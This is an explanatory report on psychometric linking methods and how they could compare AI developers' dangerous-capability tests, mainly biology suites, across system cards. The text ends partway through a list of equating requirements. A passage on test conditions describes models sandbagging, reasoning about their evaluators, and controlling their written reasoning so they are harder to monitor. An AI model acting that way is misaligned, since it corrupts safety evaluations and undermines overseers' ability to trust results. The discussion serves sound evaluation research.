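# Linking results from different tests, from equating to social moderation, and its use for dangerous AI capabilities

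## What linking means and how its levels are named

Linking means relating scores on one test to scores on another. Psychometrics, the science of educational and psychological testing, ranks linking methods on five levels. Equating, the highest level, makes scores on two tests interchangeable. Social moderation, the lowest, relies on judges to decide which performances on different tests count as comparable. Schools, universities and armies were the first to need linking. AI developers now need it too, because they test their models for dangerous abilities and do not all use the same tests.

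Suppose that two developers, A and B, each test whether their newest model could carry out a serious cyberattack. A's model solves 62 per cent of 50 hacking exercises, and B's model solves 30 per cent of 20 different exercises that B wrote itself. B's model could still be the more dangerous one, because B's exercises may be much harder or require a different skill, or B may have put less into elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts, computing budget and training that draw out a model's best performance. Anyone who wants to say which model is closer to a danger threshold (the level of capability at which a developer's policy or a rule requires stronger safeguards) needs a link between the two sets of exercises, and needs to know how strong a conclusion that link can support.

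Auditors and officials may soon have to make such comparisons. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that six AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story of December 2026 in The Jerusalem Post, names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Unless the six companies settle on common tests, an auditor with two of them as clients, or an official comparing several audits, will face the problem of developers A and B.

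### Tests, scores and linking functions

A test consists of tasks, conditions for taking them, and rules that turn the responses into a numerical score. A developer's task suite for one dangerous capability is a test in this sense, and the models are the test takers. The construct is the ability or property that the test makers want to measure, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. The blueprint is their specification of the test's content, format, difficulty and conditions. Two suites can share a construct but have different blueprints. Reliability is the degree to which a test taker's score would repeat on a fresh but equivalent set of tasks. Other things being equal, a score from 20 exercises depends more on luck than a score from 50, so B's score has the wider margin of error.

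Holland (2007), in *A Framework and History for Score Linking*, defined a link as a transformation, called the linking function, from a score on one test to a score on another. The usual illustration is temperature, where multiplying degrees Celsius by 9/5 and adding 32 converts 35°C to 95°F. The example comes from *Coming to Terms*, a chapter of an interim report by a committee of the US National Research Council, an advisory body. The committee acknowledged that linking tests is less straightforward. The two temperature scales measure the same physical quantity, and the conversion between them is exact. Analysts have to estimate a function between two tests from the results of particular test takers, and some error remains even when content and format match perfectly, according to the National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a chapter of the final report.

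Two recipes cover much of the practice. Both start from a linking group, the test takers whose results serve to estimate the link. The linear recipe uses the group's mean score on each test (μ) and the standard deviation (σ), a measure of how widely the scores spread. A score x on test X becomes

y = μ(Y) + [σ(Y) / σ(X)] × [x − μ(X)]

on test Y, so that a score one standard deviation above the mean on X goes to the score one standard deviation above the mean on Y. The equipercentile recipe matches ranks instead. If 75 per cent of the group score 122 or less on X, and 75 per cent score 257 or less on Y, then 122 on X corresponds to 257 on Y. Repeating this for every percentile gives a complete conversion table.

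Either recipe can produce a worthless link with no sign that it is worthless. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) repeats the psychometrician Neil Dorans's point that an analyst could align the scales of two sets of independent random numbers, and the result would predict nothing. Holland notes that psychometricians use the same equipercentile function for equating, for calibration and for several weaker links. The level of a link depends on how alike the tests are and on the data used to estimate the function, so a reader cannot tell the level from the conversion table alone.

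### Three ways of collecting the data

When two groups take different tests and their scores differ, one test may have been harder or one group may have been more able. A link should adjust for differences in difficulty but preserve differences in ability. Nobody can separate the two for developers A and B, because each developer ran only its own model on only its own suite. Psychometricians have three basic designs for separating difficulty from ability.

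The single-group design is the most direct. The same people take both tests, so differences in ability between groups don't affect the comparison. The design also yields the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Virginia used this design in 1997, when it replaced one commercial school test, the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, with another, the Stanford 9. In a representative sample of 596 students, scores on the two eighth-grade mathematics tests correlated at 0.81. The National Research Council called this correlation high but said it still indicated substantive differences between the tests.

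In the single-group design, taking one test can affect the result on the other. Students get tired, find a hint for the second test in the first, or learn something in the weeks between. Testers can have half the group start with each test, which balances the effects of order but does not remove them. An AI model that starts each task with a clean memory avoids most of these problems, so the design suits models better than students, provided that developers let their models take each other's test suites.

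In the equivalent-groups design, each test taker takes only one test. Testers usually split a large group at random, give one test to each half, and rely on chance to make the halves equal in ability. This works with thousands of pupils, but a random split of a dozen frontier models could easily put the three strongest in the same half, and the analyst would then mistake their strength for an easy test.

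The anchor design allows the groups to differ in ability. One group takes tests A and C, and the other takes tests B and C. The results on C, the anchor, show how far the groups differ in ability, and any remaining difference between A and B is treated as a difference in difficulty. AI developers would each run their own suite plus a small common set of tasks, which requires much less of them than swapping whole suites. But neither group took both A and B, so the analyst has to make assumptions about how each would have done on the test it didn't take. Holland describes three sets of assumptions in use, which generally produce different linking functions from the same data but agree when the two groups come from the same population. The anchor should also have the same content as the tests it connects, and it is usually less reliable than they are because it is usually shorter.

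### Five levels, and the plan that prompted them

The table gives the five levels in their most familiar order, strongest first.

| Level | What the tests must have in common |
|---|---|
| Equating | One blueprint, and with it the same construct, similar difficulty and reliability, and the same testing conditions |
| Calibration | One construct; accuracy and difficulty may differ |
| Projection | A linking group that took both tests, and scores that correlate; the constructs may differ |
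| Statistical moderation | A reference group, or an anchor that stands in for one, in which test takers' positions can be compared |
| Social moderation | A standard against which judges can place performances on either test |

This ranking grew out of a dispute about American schools. In January 1992 the National Council on Education Standards and Testing, which Congress had created the year before, proposed national standards without a national examination. States, alone or in groups, would choose or build their own tests, and officials would compare all the results against the common standards. The proposal was politically attractive because no state had to give up control of its tests, but it assumed that one state's essay marks and another state's multiple-choice scores could be converted to a common scale.

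In *Linking Educational Assessments*, a policy report for the Educational Testing Service, Mislevy (1992) argued that statistics cannot make arbitrary tests interchangeable, and cautioned just as much against relying on a single test. A score summarizes how somebody did on particular tasks. If a test contains no essays, no conversion of its scores will recover what an essay would have shown about the student's writing. Instead of a universal conversion, Mislevy offered a series of weaker and stronger links, each with its own requirements for the tests and its own limits on what users may conclude.

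The components were old. Holland traces the dispute over comparable scores back at least to 1914, when Truman Kelley attacked a proposal to reconcile two ways of marking handwriting by multiplying each set of marks by whatever factor brought its average to 50. Kelley showed that this could give absurd results and recommended instead subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which leads to the linear recipe above. Examining boards in England already used the word "moderation" for their own way of making results from different examinations comparable.

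### Where the versions of the ranking differ

*Linking Results of Distinct Assessments* (Linn, 1993) kept five types of link but listed them in a different order. The National Research Council's committee took up the scheme at the end of the decade because Americans were again arguing about whether links among existing tests could replace a new national test. According to Moses's summary, the committee concluded that the states' tests differed too much in content, format, margin of error, use and consequences for this to work.

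In 2006, Holland and Dorans reorganized linking methods into three categories: predicting, scale aligning (putting scores from different tests on a common scale) and equating. Holland described the scheme again in 2007, and Moses largely follows it in the 2025 edition of *Educational Measurement*, a standard handbook of the field.

| Version | Kinds of link, with equating first | Meaning of "calibration" | Place of expert judgement |
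|---|---|---|---|
| Mislevy, 1992 | Equating, calibration, projection, statistical moderation, social moderation | Same construct, different blueprint or accuracy | Social moderation, the last level |
| Linn, 1993 | Equating, calibration, statistical moderation, prediction, social moderation | Same construct, different reliability or difficulty | Social moderation, last in the list |
| National Research Council, 1999 | Equating, calibration, projection, moderation (statistical or social) | Same framework, different specifications and statistical properties | One of two forms of moderation, the weakest level |
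| Holland, 2007 | Equating, scale aligning, predicting | Same construct and similar difficulty, different reliability | None |
| Moses, 2025 | Equating, concordance, vertical scaling, battery scaling, predicting and projecting | Moses avoids the term | No link of its own |

The newer names include concordance, vertical scaling and battery scaling. A concordance connects tests of similar constructs that follow different blueprints, such as the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. Vertical scaling puts tests for successive school grades on one scale. Battery scaling gives tests of different abilities the same distribution of scores in one group, so a student can see whether they are stronger in mathematics or reading. Holland's scheme uses the name anchor scaling for what Mislevy and Linn called statistical moderation. It is closely related to battery scaling but is for cases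 where different groups take the different tests.

Everyone ranks equating highest and reserves it for tests that are already nearly the same, but they disagree about where to rank projection. Mislevy and the National Research Council put it third, above both forms of moderation, while Linn lists statistical moderation ahead of it. Holland and Moses put it furthest from equating, because predicting scores on one test from scores on another does not require the tests to measure the same construct, be equally reliable, or meet any other requirement of equating.

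Much of this disagreement comes from ranking links by different criteria. Projection ranks lowest by how much the tests must have in common, but it does fairly well by how far a user can trust the result, because it is based on test takers who took both tests and comes with an estimate of its own error. Moses calls it the least restrictive type of link, but also reports that specialists recommend it over scale aligning when two tests correlate weakly, because its predictions are more accurate. For an auditor, how far the result can be trusted seems the more relevant criterion.

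"Calibration" is a worse case because it names several different operations. William Angoff used it in 1971 for what others call vertical scaling. In item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test taker, it means estimating the properties of tasks so that they lie on a common scale. Holland restricts it to tests that differ in reliability, the classic example being a short form and a long form of one test. *Coming to Terms* uses the word most loosely, calling any two different tests "calibrated" once their scores are on the same scale. Forecasters use it for something unrelated to linking, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. So if a developer announced that it had calibrated its suite against another developer's, readers would have to ask what it had done. From here on, this report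 follows Linn and uses "calibration" to mean relating tests of the same construct, which may differ in accuracy or difficulty, to one common scale.

Expert judgement is no longer part of the ranking. The three versions from the 1990s all include social moderation, in which judges agree on what counts as comparable work, though the National Research Council allowed it, like statistical moderation, only for some very general comparisons. Social moderation does not fit Holland's scheme, where every link needs scores from one or more samples of test takers and a method of calculating a function from them. Moses's chapter treats human raters mainly as a source of error, since they may mark more leniently one year than the next.

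Evaluators of frontier AI models still have good reason to keep the older, longer list, which includes social moderation. Holland and Moses write chiefly about large testing programmes, which have data from many test takers. One concordance between the SAT and the ACT drew on more than 100,000 people who had taken both. In AI evaluation the test takers are models, and there are far fewer of them.

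### What makes one link stronger than another

The most demanding criterion is interchangeability, which means that users can use either score for any purpose without asking which test it came from. If developers A and B had equated their suites, an auditor could convert A's 62 per cent into a score on B's suite, compare it with B's danger threshold on that suite, and treat the result as if A's model had taken B's exercises. Only equating aims for interchangeable scores, and Holland lists five requirements that tests must meet for it to succeed. All weaker links restrict how the scores can be used.

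Symmetry is easier to check. A link is symmetric if converting a score from X to Y and back again returns the original score. The linear and equipercentile recipes pass. Prediction by regression, the standard statistical method for estimating one quantity from another, does not. Its formula differs from the linear one only by the correlation between the tests, ρ:

predicted y = μ(Y) + ρ × [σ(Y) / σ(X)] × [x − μ(X)]

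If two suites each have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and their scores have a correlation of 0.6, regression predicts that a model with 70 on suite X will score 62 on suite Y. Predicting back from 62 on Y gives about 57 on X. The linear method would convert 70 on X to 70 on Y, and back to 70 on X. Regression pulls every prediction towards the average, so the predicted scores also spread less than real ones would, with a standard deviation of 6 here instead of 10.

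The predicted 62 is the correct best guess for a single model. But the pull toward the average is greatest for the most extreme scores, including those of the most capable models, so anyone who reads the prediction as an actual result on suite Y will tend to underrate those models. If the danger threshold on Y were 65, the prediction would fall below it even though the model might well score above it.

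A link is population invariant if it comes out the same whichever group of test takers the analyst uses to estimate it. Moses explains that the conversion between the ACT and the SAT differs for men and women and across ethnic groups, largely because mathematics made up 25 per cent of the matched ACT total and 50 per cent of the matched SAT total. Moses and Dorans found that links between school districts' average scores on different tests varied from state to state, even where those averages correlated at 0.98 or more. Two AI test suites that weight programming and planning differently could have the same problem, with one conversion for models trained heavily on code and another for the rest.

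Researchers have long disagreed about how much invariance to expect across groups of test takers. John Flanagan wrote in 1951 that comparability for all types of groups was "strictly and logically impossible". Twenty years later, Angoff wanted a conversion to be independent of the individuals who supplied the data. Holland takes a more practical position between the two. He holds that in equating, the group's influence on the conversion should be small or negligible, and that where it is not, the scores are not interchangeable.

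Links also differ in the range of questions they can be used to answer. After Virginia linked its old and new school tests, the state compared students' actual results on the new test with predictions from the previous year's results on the old one. The two agreed closely for the state as a whole but varied substantially for individual districts. *Coming to Terms* similarly notes that a link may be accurate enough to sort schools by quality but too unstable to classify one student's proficiency. Checking a model against a danger threshold is like classifying one student, because it concerns a single model. A link good enough to show that models in general are becoming better at hacking could still be too imprecise to show that developer A's model has crossed developer B's threshold.

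## How dangerous capability tests differ between developers

Developers' task suites can be compared most closely in biology. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all tested whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and some of their tests have a common origin. Developers describe such tests in a system card or model report, the safety document released with a new model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 dates from 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) from 17 November. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes several of OpenAI's newer biology tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), of 30 October, lists others. The Google entries below come from an older report, the June 2025 one on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) analysed in *What do model reports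 say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Google may test differently now.

| Test | Reported by | Task and format | Scoring and comparison | Shared or private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Anthropic; OpenAI and Google in 2025 | Troubleshooting questions with images; select one answer or all correct ones | Share correct; experts averaged 22.1% | Shared, in several versions |
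| ProtocolQA | OpenAI; Anthropic and Google in 2025 | Questions on laboratory protocols; OpenAI made them open-ended | Share correct | Shared questions, different formats |
| Long-form virology | Anthropic | Two multi-step tasks on acquiring a pathogen | 0 to 1; notable above 0.80 | Anthropic with outside partners |
| DNA screening evasion | Anthropic | Design DNA that passes gene-synthesis companies' checks | Five criteria for each of ten pathogens | From SecureBio, an outside tester |
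| RNA sequence design | Anthropic | Predict the function of RNA sequences and design better ones | Rank correlation and best design; 57 human participants | Private sequences |
| AAV capsid packaging | Anthropic; OpenAI lists the same title | Predict which altered virus shells will assemble | Compared with a protein language model; no human baseline | Private sequences at Anthropic |
| Expert red teaming | Anthropic | Specialists develop an attack scenario with the model | Ratings of 0–4 for uplift and 0–3 for feasibility | Private |
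| Bio-Probe | OpenAI | Estimate the probability that an experiment supports a hypothesis | Checked against 21 experimental results | Private |
| EUREKA-Bench | OpenAI | Invent methods for prediction tasks in biology | Accuracy and novelty graded separately | Internal to OpenAI |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy | Google in 2025 | Chemistry and biology questions | Share correct | Shared |

The VCT and ProtocolQA are the only tests here that all three developers have reported, and the developers did not all use the same version. Another common test could be packaging the capsid, or protein shell, of AAV, a harmless virus that gene therapists use to deliver DNA. Anthropic's task consists of 1,000 unpublished sequences from the company Dyno Therapeutics. OpenAI's task has the same title, but an auditor would have to confirm that the sequences, budget and scoring match before using it as an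 anchor.

The scores are also in different units. On the capsid task, Anthropic reports the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the DNA task, guessing scores close to 0. A score of 0.6 would therefore be mediocre on the capsid task but alarming on the DNA task.

The next table covers the conditions and thresholds of the two developers with documents from late 2026.

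| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | RNA design: two hours of tool use, one million tokens, eight attempts. Capsid task: 24 hours, two million tokens, eight attempts for each condition | No full description in the 2025 report on its o3 model, according to Reed and colleagues |
| Safeguards | Off for several tests on known weapons; final version of the model for automated tests on novel weapons | Outside testers ran GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards on and off |
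| Danger threshold | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using a known weapon. CB-2: replacing the scarce experts needed to develop a novel one | High and Critical, with separate evaluations for each |

No single score decides whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it falls short of CB-2, largely because people who worked with it found its ideas unoriginal and its scientific judgement poor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the next version, released in November, was also below CB-2, but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Anthropic has also revised the threshold, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI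 rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry. Expert judges would need to decide whether High and CB-1 describe the same capability.

This complicates the example of developers A and B, which assumed that B's threshold was a score on B's suite. Even with a perfect conversion between suites, an auditor would need someone to judge at what score the danger begins.

### Differences of construct

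Anthropic has separate tests for two different abilities, helping a novice make a known weapon and replacing a leading specialist in the search for a new one. MCNAIR noted in an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision that Anthropic already treats several of its models as having the first, lesser ability, so its assessment now focuses on whether they can replace or speed up experts. A developer whose models are further behind might still test mostly for help to novices, but both developers would publish their results under the heading of biological risk.

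The suites also measure both knowledge and practical help, and Mythos 5.1's results on the two differed widely. The model scored 0.58 on the VCT, more than twice the expert average. In one of eight attempts at the RNA task, its predictions beat those of the best human participant. But biology experts who developed scenarios with the model gave it a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, the rating for insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. An auditor who converted VCT scores into expert ratings by matching ranks would be treating knowledge and practical help as the same construct.

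Tests also differ in whether a person takes part. Turner quotes OpenAI's account of a Sequitur Research exercise that measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, using three harmless organisms as stand-ins. Anthropic's expert red teaming measures what a person and a model achieve together. A model might do well on only one of these tests, because it could work well alone but advise people poorly, or advise well but need somebody to catch its mistakes.

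Even one developer's tests can change within weeks. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired biologists with AI specialists and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. In the November exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or one about rare earths. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Those two numbers can be compared, but neither has an obvious counterpart in the crop exercise. To compare the results in its September and November reports, Anthropic would need to link them.

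### Differences of accuracy

A suite can measure the right ability and still measure it imprecisely. With n tasks and k attempts at each, the error variance of an average score is roughly

σ²(tasks) / n + σ²(attempts) / (n × k)

where σ(tasks) is the spread of the model's true success rate from one task to another, and σ(attempts) is the random variation between attempts at the same task. More attempts shrink only the second term. If success rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 across tasks, a suite of two tasks has a standard error of at least 0.21 however often the model repeats them. With 50 tasks the minimum falls to 0.04.

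Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two tasks in Anthropic's long-form virology test. Both scores are above Anthropic's mark of 0.80, but they are weak evidence of how the model would do on a third task of the same kind. This matters less if Anthropic only wants to measure performance on those two tasks. But anyone linking the test to another developer's suite is treating the tasks as a sample of something wider.

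A small change to the VCT can reverse the order of two models. Anthropic recently updated its version to support newer models' reasoning settings. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which seems reasonable. If so, a gap of three or four points between two developers' models on two versions of the VCT would not be meaningful either.

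Human graders also add error. Two of Anthropic's chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, meaning it provided no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. With so few raters, a developer's score depends heavily on which experts it recruits.

A test can also be too easy to separate strong models. In its 2025 report on o3, OpenAI used a version of the VCT in which the model picks a single answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on the harder version, where they had to identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. No linking function could have recovered the nine-point gap from the easier version's scores, because it would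 convert 59 per cent to the same number for both models.

### Differences of conditions

Budgets are the easiest condition to compare, where developers publish them. Anthropic also ran a version of the RNA task with 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Anthropic warns against comparing these results with the human baseline, because people had two to three hours and no such reports. The same warning would apply to a comparison with another developer's model tested on the shorter budget.

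Safeguards can change a score much more, because a model gets no credit for a task it refuses, even if it could do it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. With the external biological filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test of evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request. A reader who saw only the two variants' scores might conclude that the later one was less capable.

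Anthropic ran several tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, from which it had removed the training to refuse harmful requests. This version still occasionally refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses its testers found were more pronounced in it than in the final model. The scores in one system card can therefore come from two slightly different versions of a model. Anthropic still thinks its conclusions hold, but with modestly less confidence.

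A model that suspects it is taking a test may also refuse more often, try harder, or deliberately do badly, the last of which AI researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's August risk report lists as one limit of its misalignment assessment that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", a term for a model reasoning about how somebody will evaluate it. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use, but it found the model unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

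Test awareness complicates linking because analysts cannot set it to the same level in both suites, as they can with a time limit. An exam-style question looks like a test, while a long task with realistic files may not. If one developer's models detect this difference more often than another's, or change their behavior differently in response, the link between the suites will depend on whose models the analyst used. The link would then lack population invariance even if both suites measured the same ability.

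### What developers disclose about their tests

An auditor can allow for these differences only if developers describe them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for this purpose in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for chemical and biological risks, but not expert red teaming or trials that measure how much a model helps people.

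STREAM is a checklist in six parts:

- **Threat relevance:** the threat the test represents, the results that would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability, and an example task.
- **Construction and scoring:** the number and type of tasks, the scoring method, and how graders worked and how well they agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the techniques used to draw out its performance.
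- **Model performance:** average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how people performed and under what conditions, or why another comparison is more suitable.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, forecasts, the time available for review, and disagreements.

Where a detail could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

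Reed and colleagues assessed three model reports from spring 2025 against this checklist: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports with relatively detailed information about testing. All three reports predate STREAM, so the comparison describes reporting habits rather than compliance. Two analysts independently rated most of the tests on each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three authors then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of Google's report, for lack of time.

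For 16 of the 23 criteria in their summary, at least one report met the criterion at least partially, and for eight, at least one report met it fully. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partially, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. None of the three reports gave an example task, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusion.

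The missing account of elicitation is the most serious gap for linking, because without it readers can't tell whether a model scored lower because it was weaker or because its testers did less to draw out its abilities. Google published labelled confidence intervals for its VCT results but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic published a human baseline but no labelled confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to beat the experts on three of six tests and to be plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On the VCT, however, the experts had taken the harder version and Gemini the easier one, so their scores also needed to be linked before they could be compared.

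Reed and colleagues covered only three reports, and their overall impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time. Anthropic's September 2026 card gives budgets, attempts and human comparisons for its RNA test. Full compliance with STREAM would let an auditor describe how two test suites differ, but it would not supply the data needed to link their results. Most linking designs need a common set of tasks, separate results for each task, or both, and the checklist includes neither.

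### Whether tests with the same label measure the same thing

Two test suites may not both measure virology skill, even if their developers say they do and the documentation supports this. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested such claims for 56 public benchmarks by running 53 models on them. They sorted the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. Seventeen covered capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, and 39 covered safety concepts such as bias and refusing harmful requests.

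Desai and colleagues borrowed two ideas from the social sciences. Tests of the same concept should rank the models similarly (convergent validity), and the rankings should agree less when the tests measure different concepts (discriminant validity). After dropping eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they calculated rank correlations for every pair of the remaining 48.

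Safety benchmarks often failed the convergence test, as pairs of tests for refusal, for detecting unsafe content or for bias frequently had correlations near or below zero. Capability benchmarks agreed well, but tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as closely as with other tests of reasoning. Desai and colleagues also fitted item response models to the answers on individual tasks. When both benchmarks tested capabilities, giving each AI model a separate ability for each benchmark improved predictions only slightly over giving it one ability for both. The improvement was larger when both tested the same safety concept.

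The scoring format of a test often mattered more than the concept it measured. When Desai and colleagues used both shared concept and shared scoring format to explain the correlations between benchmarks, format had about twice the weight, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for concept. Benchmarks in which a language model grades free-text answers formed their own group. When the analysis separated only those benchmarks from all the others, sharing a concept no longer made similar rankings more likely.

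Prompting had a large effect too. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings of three models on 14 benchmarks with those from HELM, an existing collection of results. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on the four with formatting problems, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and Desai and colleagues' prompts did not. Three models are too few for a precise estimate, but both sets of rankings came from nominally the same tests.

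None of this transfers directly to dangerous capability suites. Desai and colleagues used only tests with a single exchange and automatic scoring, so they excluded long agentic tasks and expert ratings. They also did not separate the effect of general ability, which may raise scores on every capability test. If two biology suites rank models in the same order, it could be because both measure biological skill, both reward generally capable models, or both use the same kind of grader. A high correlation would support predicting one score from the other. To show that the suites measure the same construct, an auditor would also have to show that they agree with each other more than either agrees with, say, a programming test.

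### AI models as test takers

There are few frontier models, and many are closely related. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so they count as one test taker when estimating a link between capabilities. Successive models from one developer often share methods and training data, and tend to have similar strengths. To allow for this, Desai and colleagues calculated margins of error by resampling whole families of models, of which they had 31.

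A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information relatives add. If N models come in families of m, and results within a family correlate at r, they are worth about

N / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

unrelated models. Twelve models in three families of four, with a within-family correlation of 0.8, are worth about three and a half. That is enough to draw a line through the scores but hardly enough to test whether the line is right.

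These models are also not a random sample, because a few companies decide which models to build and which results to publish. An analyst could enlarge the linking group with older and weaker models, but this makes the link look better than it is. Suppose two suites correlate at 0.6 among frontier models. If the added models make the spread of scores on one suite two and a half times as wide, while the scatter around the line stays the same, the correlation rises to 0.88. Both suites would score new models above old ones, but they would be no better at telling apart the models near a danger threshold.

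The group of models also changes quickly. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, partly by comparing it with Mythos 5, then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and its GPT-6.2 card on 17 November. A link estimated on the September models would have needed checking in November, because new training methods could raise scores on one suite more than on the other.

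In other respects, models are much easier to test than people. They are not subject to the fatigue and order effects of the single-group design, and separate copies of one model can take both suites at the same time. Repeating a task eight times, as Anthropic did, shows how much of a score is luck. Testers can also change a single condition and keep everything else about the test taker the same, which is impossible with people. SecureBio did this by running the same model with and without safeguards, which measures the safeguards' effect directly.

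All of this depends on access, because one developer would have to run its model on a rival's private tasks, or an outside body would need both the tasks and versions of both models without safeguards. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, reported first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Developers that swapped whole test suites before release would have to fit the work into a similar period for each new model. The tasks would also have to stay secret afterwards, because the next model may learn the answers if the tasks leak into its training data.

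## Equating: scores that can replace one another

School and army testers had to deal with leaked questions long before AI developers did, and their usual remedy was to write a new form of the test. Forms are versions of one test that follow the same blueprint, so they cover the same content in the same proportions but with different questions. Test writers try to make the forms equally hard but rarely succeed exactly. Equating estimates the remaining difference in difficulty and adjusts the scores for it, so that test takers can expect the same score whichever form they get.

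In the First World War, the American army had five forms of its Alpha intelligence test to make coaching harder. According to a 1920 account quoted by Holland, the testers chose questions for each form at random. This made the forms very similar, although Form B "proved more difficult than the other forms". The army apparently left the scores unadjusted, even though the statistics for adjusting them already existed. The College Board gave two forms of the SAT in 1938 and was equating its forms by 1941.

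### Three formulas for aligning two forms

To equate a new test form X with an old form Y, an analyst gives both forms to the same test takers, or one form to each of two equivalent groups. The analyst then looks for a function e(x) that turns a score x on X into a score on Y. Kolen (1988) describes three such functions in *Traditional Equating Methodology*, which differ in how much of the two score distributions they align.

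Mean equating aligns only the averages:

e(x) = x − μ(X) + μ(Y)

Mislevy illustrated equating with two thermometers whose readings differ by 2.8 degrees on average. If X reads higher, the formula becomes e(x) = x − 2.8, and a reading of 75.0 on X becomes 72.2 on Y. Equating removes the average difference but doesn't make either thermometer more accurate. Their readings will still differ on some days after the adjustment, because each thermometer has its own random errors.

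Linear equating uses the recipe from the first section, which matches the spread of the scores as well as the mean. In Kolen's example, the new form has a mean of 77 and a standard deviation of 10, and the old form has a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 9, so a score of x on the new form is equivalent to e(x) = 72 + 0.9 × (x − 77) on the old form. Mean equating subtracts five points from every score, so 87 becomes 82 and 67 becomes 62. Linear equating turns 87 into 81 and 67 into 63, so it can allow for a new form that is six points easier for strong test takers but only four points easier for weak ones.

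Equipercentile equating aligns the whole distribution:

e(x) = G⁻¹(F(x))

F(x) is the proportion of the group that scores x or less on the new form. G is the same function for the old form, and G⁻¹ converts a proportion back to a score. Kolen applied this method to two 40-question forms of the ACT mathematics test, with data from more than 3,000 test takers. A score of 20 on the new form and a score of about 17 on the old form were both just below the middle of the group, so 20 became 17. A score of 25 became 23.

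Linear equating gave similar results in the middle of the ACT range but different ones at the extremes, where few people score. This is a problem for AI, because the models nearest a danger threshold will often be at the top of the range. In a group of a dozen models, F rises in steps of one twelfth, and the upper end of an equipercentile table would depend on one or two models. Mean equating estimates only one number, so it works better with small groups, but it assumes that the difference in difficulty is the same for weak and strong models.

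### Five requirements

All three formulas produce a conversion table. Whether users can treat the converted scores as real ones depends on five requirements, which Holland and Neil Dorans set out in 2000:

- Both forms measure the same construct.
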